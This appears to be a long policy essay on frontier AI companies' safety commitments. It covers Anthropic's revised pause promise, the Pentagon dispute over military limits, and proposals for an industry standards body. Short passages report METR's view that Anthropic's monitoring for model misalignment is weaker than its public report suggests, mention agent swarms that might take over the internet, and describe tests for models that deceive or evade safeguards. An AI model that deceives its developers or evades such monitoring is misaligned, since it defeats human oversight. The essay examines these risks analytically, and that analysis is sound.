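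Some of that temptation remains. The surviving promises to delay, and the automatic outside review, apply only once Anthropic decides that a model is highly capable. Anthropic revised that definition in April and again in July, and now counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is causing progress to accelerate dramatically, roughly doubling its pace. In July it made clear that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that it was trying to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. That is believable, but Anthropic is asking for a lot of trust by changing the definition while its models approach it.

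The early record on the softer goals is good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding ways around the company's bioweapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, but reported finishing in October 2026, almost three months early. It made the comparison itself, so this is evidence that it takes the roadmap seriously, not independent proof that the system works.

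Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic sets out its argument there in eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low. METR (2026) published an outside review of the section on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

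That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. In the same review, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy, so it was not opposed to such policies when it reviewed the report. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see withheld examples and still publish its criticism. But if METR is right about the monitoring, people who read only the public report got too favorable an impression of that monitoring. Anthropic is more honest in the new policy about what it will promise, but it has not yet shown that readers can rely on its own account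 of the risks.

### Pause promises at other companies

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, so a company that wanted to avoid pausing could set them high.

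Several companies' frameworks also had conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework was worded more firmly, and committed the company to stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk until it could reduce that risk.

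Williams and Freund worried that competitors would treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made theirs conditional the year before. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, gave none of them an overall grade above C+ in its 2025 editions.

The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In November 2026 it and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary. Its low grades therefore reflect a view of how much safety is enough, and a reader with a different view might grade more generously. It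 is easier to check whether a company has weakened a written promise, because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

Conditional promises also affect one another. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model to match its competitors' safeguards only if all its close competitors have strong safeguards. Each time a competitor weakens its own promise, that condition becomes less likely to hold. If OpenAI and Anthropic may each relax their standards because the other has, both can do so without breaking their written promises. The same clauses could in principle keep standards high if every company started with high standards and could see that the others had too.

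### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the removal of the promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

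The signatories were an unusual mixture, from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. It is therefore hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but it is also less clear what they agreed on. Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless and someone who thinks it exaggerates the dangers to impress people could both sign the same sentence. The statement was also only about Anthropic, whose competitors had made weaker promises to begin with and might do no better by the same standard. Anthropic attracted more anger because it had promised more, as Ashforth and Gibbs's theory about protesting too much would predict.

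Amodei answered the main charge in an essay published on 30 November. He denied that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wrote that the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible, so that competitors feel pressure to copy them. He accepted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this tension. He still considered a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the 2023 policy, which required a pause whenever particular safeguards were late.

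Amodei also announced that Anthropic would put off the main stage of training for its next model until at least January to work on safety and security, and stressed that no incident had forced the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. More than 100 employees would move from building models to safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial".

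Nine months after Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone, it did roughly that by delaying a model release, at least for a few weeks. The delay is better evidence of concern than anything in the policy, because it gives competitors time to catch up. But it may have hurt Anthropic less than the company had feared. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, so Anthropic was not slowing down while its main rival continued at full speed.

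Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could have asked whether particular safeguards were in place before training resumed. This time training will resume when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. The company also says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The difference follows from Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, since a company can wait longer without falling behind if its competitors have to wait too.

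## Promises to limit military use

Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and competing before it withdrew its promise to pause. Promises to limit military use are more likely to be tested, because a government may ask for exactly what a company has ruled out. Google and OpenAI loosened their limits as they took on more defence work. In February 2026 Anthropic kept two of its limits when the Pentagon demanded that it drop them, and the government tried to stop everyone who does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic.

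### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June Google decided not to renew the contract. A few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed what the company would not build.

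The list included weapons, other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The words "principal purpose" also left room for general tools that an army could use in an attack. In 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

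Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They may well have been sincere, since the war in Ukraine had changed many people's minds about defence work. But the staff who had won the pledge also had less power to protect it by then. In April 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. If a company makes a promise because its staff might leave, the promise will probably weaken once the company stops worrying about losing them.

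### OpenAI's change of policy

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. The new version had a rule not to "harm yourself or others", with weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer, and many people learned that the military ban was gone only when *The Intercept* reported it two days later. OpenAI then said it was working with a Pentagon research agency on cybersecurity and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

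Cybersecurity work is a fair reason to narrow a ban on military use, though OpenAI could have made an exception for it instead. In December 2024 the company announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to defend against drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No "weapons", and nothing with the "principal purpose" of injuring people (2018) | "Appropriate human oversight", and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law" (2025) |
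| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses (until January 2024) | Do not "harm yourself or others", for instance with weapons (from January 2024) |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also moved away from earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. When its dispute with the Pentagon began, Anthropic had already dropped some of its bans and was defending the rest.

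### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

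On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

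Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that the company objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, because the government may legally buy scattered data that AI can combine into a full picture of anyone's life. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons was practical. Amodei thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he did not think current models were reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, but would help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

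The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei e-mailed him about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

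### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Decision | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims on 27 August | Ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September |
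| Main reasoning | The government punished the company for its speech, without due process, and misused the law | The Pentagon had reason to fear that Claude would be unreliable in military operations |

The California ruling remained in effect after the Washington one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon could still keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from Defense Department work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

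The judges disagreed about how far a supplier's known objections should count against it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing tasks the company disliked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not the kind of danger the law was meant to cover. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's case therefore depended on whether Anthropic could be trusted, and Judge Lin found that officials distrusted the company mainly because of its public criticism of them.

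On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

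### Defiance, publicity or principle

Hegseth called Anthropic's refusal "a cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling" and wrote that the company's true aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, wrote in the memo justifying the designation that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its "own public relations".

Some evidence supports this reading. During the talks, Amodei published a long essay about AI and surveillance and gave an interview to *The New York Times*. But the Pentagon was campaigning in public too. In January, Hegseth had published a memo requiring "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Amodei's private e-mails were respectful and offered help with a transition. After a much angrier internal message leaked, Amodei (2026) used *Where things stand with the Department of War* to apologise for the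 message's tone and offer to keep supplying models at nominal cost during the changeover. A company that mainly wanted a public fight would have had little reason to apologise or offer this help.

The officials' two charges are also hard to reconcile. One is that the limits were only for show, and the other is that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to defend them. The company would have a reason to sabotage its own product only if it sincerely cared about how the military uses Claude. In effect, taking the promise more seriously made the company look more dangerous to the Pentagon.

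A better argument for the government is that elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and that a commander needs to know a tool will work when it matters. This argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Thayer (2026), writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Even someone who agreed with both limits might find that arrangement unworkable in a war.

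The argument supports choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with and no judge prevented. It is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

Anthropic's unusually varied supporters included retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials from both parties joined them in October, warning that the appeals ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Trade associations also told the California court that their members feared the same treatment. Someone can defend a company's right to refuse without thinking that its limits are wise or its motives pure, so this support doesn't show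 how many people believed Anthropic.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's refusal looks like a good candidate for a costly signal, an act that only a sincere company can afford.

Losing the Pentagon's own business would have cost Anthropic less than 1% of its annual revenue. Their July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of up to $100 million a year. In February 2026, Anthropic reported revenue at a rate of about $14 billion a year.

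The wider ban threatened far greater losses. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic, which as a litigant had good reason to describe the harm as severe. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

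Most of the threatened loss had not happened by the summer, because the March injunction blocked the wider ban. But the injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some agencies still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, while the Pentagon was still calling the company a security threat.

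### What it gained

Members of the public noticed the refusal immediately. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of the Claude app rose by 37% on Friday 27 February and by a further 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Sensor Tower also estimated that nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday as on Friday.

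The figures can't show that the refusal caused all of this growth. Claude had already been climbing the chart since early February, when Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl. The president had also just attacked the company by name, which would make many people curious about its app whatever they thought of autonomous weapons. Some ChatGPT users were probably reacting to OpenAI's Pentagon deal instead of Anthropic's refusal. Daily figures also don't measure how many people were still using Claude a month later, or the sales to businesses that bring in most of Anthropic's money.

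The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Judge Lin answered that the injunction had been protecting the company during that time. Anthropic's models were also improving quickly, so the rise is weak evidence about whether investors approved of the company's refusal.

### Would an insincere company have refused?

In Spence's example, education signals ability because more able workers can get it more easily. Losing Pentagon business, however, costs a sincere company and an insincere one the same amount of money, so a refusal can distinguish them only if the sincere company also values the limits for their own sake.

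Suppose a company expects that refusing to drop its limits on military use would cost it $1 billion, after allowing for the chance that courts will block the punishment, and would bring in $300 million from customers and recruits who admire it. If the company doesn't care about the limits, it will give in, because refusing would leave it $700 million worse off. If it would pay $800 million to keep them, it will refuse, because it comes out $100 million ahead. But if it expects admirers to bring in $1.5 billion, it will refuse whether or not it cares about the limits, so readers learn nothing about its sincerity.

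The inference therefore depends on what Anthropic expected on 26 February, before anyone had seen the app charts. It knew about the threatened designation, which Hegseth had spelled out two days earlier, but could not have known how many people would download Claude. But it may not have fully believed the threat. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

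Staff may also have influenced the decision. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its reputation for safety, and its leaders might have expected some to leave if they gave in, as some Google employees did over Project Maven. In that case the refusal would be better evidence of what employees cared about than of the leaders' private views. A customer who only wants the limits to hold may not care whether the refusal came from the leaders' own views or from concern about losing staff.

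The refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was committed to these two limits, but much weaker evidence about its other promises. The company had dropped most of its restrictions on the Pentagon during the same negotiations, and two days before the refusal it removed its promise to pause. The two limits had also been easy to keep until then, since by Anthropic's own account they had not affected a single government mission. Almost all the harm to Anthropic from keeping them came from the government's reaction.

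### The strike on Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A strike that day hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) gives a toll of about 120 girls, and other outlets have reported higher totals. Claude was still in use during the phase-out period, and *The Washington Post* reported in March that the military was using it in the Iran campaign. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) describes Claude as embedded in the Pentagon's targeting platform.

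Nobody has publicly established whether Claude helped select the school. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated information about the site, which could have caused the mistake with or without an AI model. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that even if Claude had helped select the school, this "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

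He was right about the wording of the limits. In his February statement, he had defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". He had also written that Claude already helped with operational planning and that partially autonomous weapons were vital to defending democracy. Anyone who had read the whole statement would have known that Anthropic allowed its models to help choose targets.

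Many people probably heard only that Anthropic had red lines on autonomous weapons and had stood up to the Pentagon over them. They could easily have concluded that Claude did not help to kill people. Google employees objected in 2018 to an AI system that analysed drone footage for human operators, and by their standard a targeting platform would have been unacceptable no matter who approved the strike.

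Anthropic's reason for the limit also applies to some systems that the limit allows. The company ruled out fully autonomous weapons because its models make mistakes, but a model can make the same mistakes when a person approves its suggestions, and that person may not catch them. Suppose a system proposes 600 targets a day and ten officers each spend eight hours checking them. Each target gets eight minutes of review. If the system proposed 6,000 targets, each would get 48 seconds. Both cases comply with Anthropic's limit because a human makes the final decision, but the second is much closer to a fully autonomous weapon.

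Anthropic would also struggle to find out whether the Pentagon had broken either limit. Judge Lin found that the limits were purely contractual, and that the company had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see how the military used its model. Those findings helped Anthropic in court, because without access to the model it couldn't switch Claude off during a battle. They are less reassuring to someone who relies on the promise, because it depends on the Pentagon following the contract when Anthropic can't see whether it does.

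Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the AI Safety Index, told Krishan that the limits cover types of use and not outcomes. She said that even if Claude had made a mistake at Minab, "it's not against the red lines." The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and the Future of Life Institute recommends stronger safeguards on military use.

A company would struggle to turn that criticism into a promise it could keep. No supplier can guarantee that an army will never hit a school. To promise anything close to that, Anthropic would have to watch individual operations and be able to stop them, which is the veto that Hegseth accused it of wanting and that Amodei has repeatedly disclaimed. The company could ask for more modest terms, such as a minimum time for checking each target, or a report whenever its model contributed to a strike that killed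 civilians. The Pentagon would probably have refused those terms too, since it rejected two limits that had never hindered its operations.

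## What executives say in public, and how it changes the reading

Anthropic published its limits on military use in February 2026, but many people learned how much those limits allowed only in June, when Amodei told an interviewer that helping to select a target would not have crossed them. Chief executives often explain their companies' promises in interviews, testimony, essays and remarks at events such as the White House signing of September 2026. They can also change a promise, as Altman did when he turned OpenAI's compute pledge, originally for one team, into a figure for safety work across the whole company.

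Sometimes a commitment appears only in an executive's own writing. Weinberg notes in *AI’s ‘Pacing’ Obsession Misses Real Political Problem* that Amodei tends to publish his most important messages as essays on his personal website. In one of these, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The company's Responsible Scaling Policy dated from July, so anyone who read only the policy would have missed this commitment. An essay also has no numbered versions for readers to compare.

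People mostly explain executives' warnings about AI in one of three ways. The executive may be sincerely worried, may be advertising how powerful the product is, or may want rules that suit the company, and all three can be true of the same speech.

### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

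There is decent evidence that Altman was sincere. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI model to advertise then and no competitors to shut out.

*Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows*, a short blog post, quotes the charge that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support regulation "to lock out upstart challengers". Licensing could have that effect. If a licence costs $10 million, a company with $1 billion in revenue can pay for it with 1% of a year's sales, while a start-up with $5 million can't pay at all. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told senators that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and should apply only above a certain level of capability. That answers part of the charge, but such a threshold protects a start-up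 only until its models are good enough to compete with OpenAI's.

The marketing explanation is harder to test. Saying that a product needs a government licence makes it sound powerful, but ChatGPT was already famous before the Senate hearing and had little need for the publicity.

Eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating". Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. In June *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to ease the same law. The company had argued that GPT-3, its general-purpose model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and gave their developers fewer duties.

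Critics called this hypocrisy, though the two positions are technically compatible. In Washington, Altman wanted licences for models above a threshold, and in Brussels, OpenAI objected to strict rules for a model that would have fallen well below it. But this position was also convenient for OpenAI, because rules for future models would place no immediate burden on it, whereas the EU was proposing rules for the kind of product it was already selling.

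Altman's later statements are harder to reconcile. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. By July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release, and a body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. AI had changed a great deal in the meantime, so Altman may have had good reasons to change his mind twice. His positions in 2023 and 2025 also suited the administration in power. His support for a slowdown in September 2026 suited it less, since President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as hoaxes.

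A company's general request for regulation is a poor guide to how it will treat a particular bill. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER act is more informative. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the act as a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers of the most advanced models to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If Congress passes it, OpenAI will have to comply even if Sam Altman has changed his mind again.

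### Amodei and the charge of regulatory capture

Economists have long suspected that companies want rules for their own benefit. George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack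 "perplexing".

Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had just supported was aimed at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups but a weaker one to the charge of self-interest, because the law mainly required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Anthropic had already published a framework in 2023. When California considered a stricter bill in 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to weaken several parts of it before giving it cautious support.

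Amodei's warnings grew more urgent in 2026. In January he published a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI, which Quartz called a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei had himself raised the problem of money. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called the "trillions of dollars per year" that AI could earn "the trap", because people would find it very hard to restrain anything so valuable. In June he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) correctly predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

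In September he called on the industry to slow down. He said AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which might outrun people's ability to control it. The Hugging Face incident also worried him, because he thought that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

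Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, summarises Sacks's retort as "You Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down". In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

The retort is a fair test of sincerity, because someone who believes that a product may soon cause a disaster can stop making it. Amodei answered that Anthropic would take the first step alone, but that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support. The legal concern has some basis, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. But a company can slow down without an agreement. Anthropic itself later did, though a delay of a few weeks is a modest sacrifice compared with the danger Amodei described.

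The charge of regulatory capture comes from both left and right. In the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Doescher (2026), *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. On the left, Noah (2026), *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. People who agree that Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic can therefore want opposite things from the government.

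Karpf (2026) makes the most careful version of the argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but thinks the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of others, and that Amodei can revise them whenever they hinder the company.

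Karpf's best point is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work in the same office, many will eventually apply for a job at the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the result to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

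This risk is real, though the early evidence is better than Karpf feared. METR, the evaluator Amodei named, published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report a month later. But Anthropic still decides whether METR gets access, and a law would take that decision away from the company.

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that rules often have two kinds of supporter. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because they could then sell more. With AI, the same person may have both kinds of motive. If so, proving that Amodei is sincere or that Anthropic would profit from his plan would not show whether the plan is good.

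His opponents have interests too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the warnings "irresponsible" and said that fears of AI destroying humanity were not "grounded on science". Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI models, and would sell fewer in a slowdown.

### A watchdog that the industry pays for

On 14 July 2026, two months before Amodei's call to slow down, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In it, he asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

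Developers would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its release in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

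Hassabis held talks with the White House, European officials and competing companies before he called for a standards body, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). He told Axios that the heads of the other leading developers broadly agreed, and that he hoped to have the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

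*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists the endorsements that followed the proposal for an industry-funded watchdog. Microsoft's chief executive supported the idea, Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. His preference is a little odd, because a watchdog that depends on an industry for its money is at least as easy to capture as a government agency. He may have objected more to the government writing the rules than to companies influencing them.

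Kahn also reports that a former head of enforcement at FINRA said its fines were too low, and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", FINRA did not apply the label to a single firm. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, thought at least 13 firms deserved it.

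These problems make it easy to see the proposal as a bid for gentle rules, and Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap". But Hassabis had a practical reason for wanting the industry's money, which was that he argued the body would need first-rate technical staff and enormous computing power. Karpf raised the same problem about the evaluators' salaries, and a government agency on an ordinary budget would face it too.

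Parts of Hassabis's essay read like an advertisement. He wrote that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and that AI's effect might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He also expected the official title of "Frontier Lab", which a developer could use in its sales brochures, to carry "significant prestige".

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three companies had been discussing the body since before Amodei's essay, and OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. By 24 September they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 and that it would have no government oversight. The companies had wanted federal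 supervision, a central part of the plan, but a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's essay, July 2026 | The companies' plan, late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it? | The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency | The federal government | No government body |
| Who has to take part? | Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Nobody, unless Congress passes a law |
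| What happens to a firm that fails? | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it | Eventually, it may not release the model in the US | The companies have not announced this |

FINRA's critics think it is too lenient, even though a federal agency oversees it and the law requires firms to join. The September plan has no such agency or law. In July, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, told Hassabis's supporters that a voluntary scheme needed a "clear and precise roadmap" for becoming mandatory. The plan seems further from that than the essay was.

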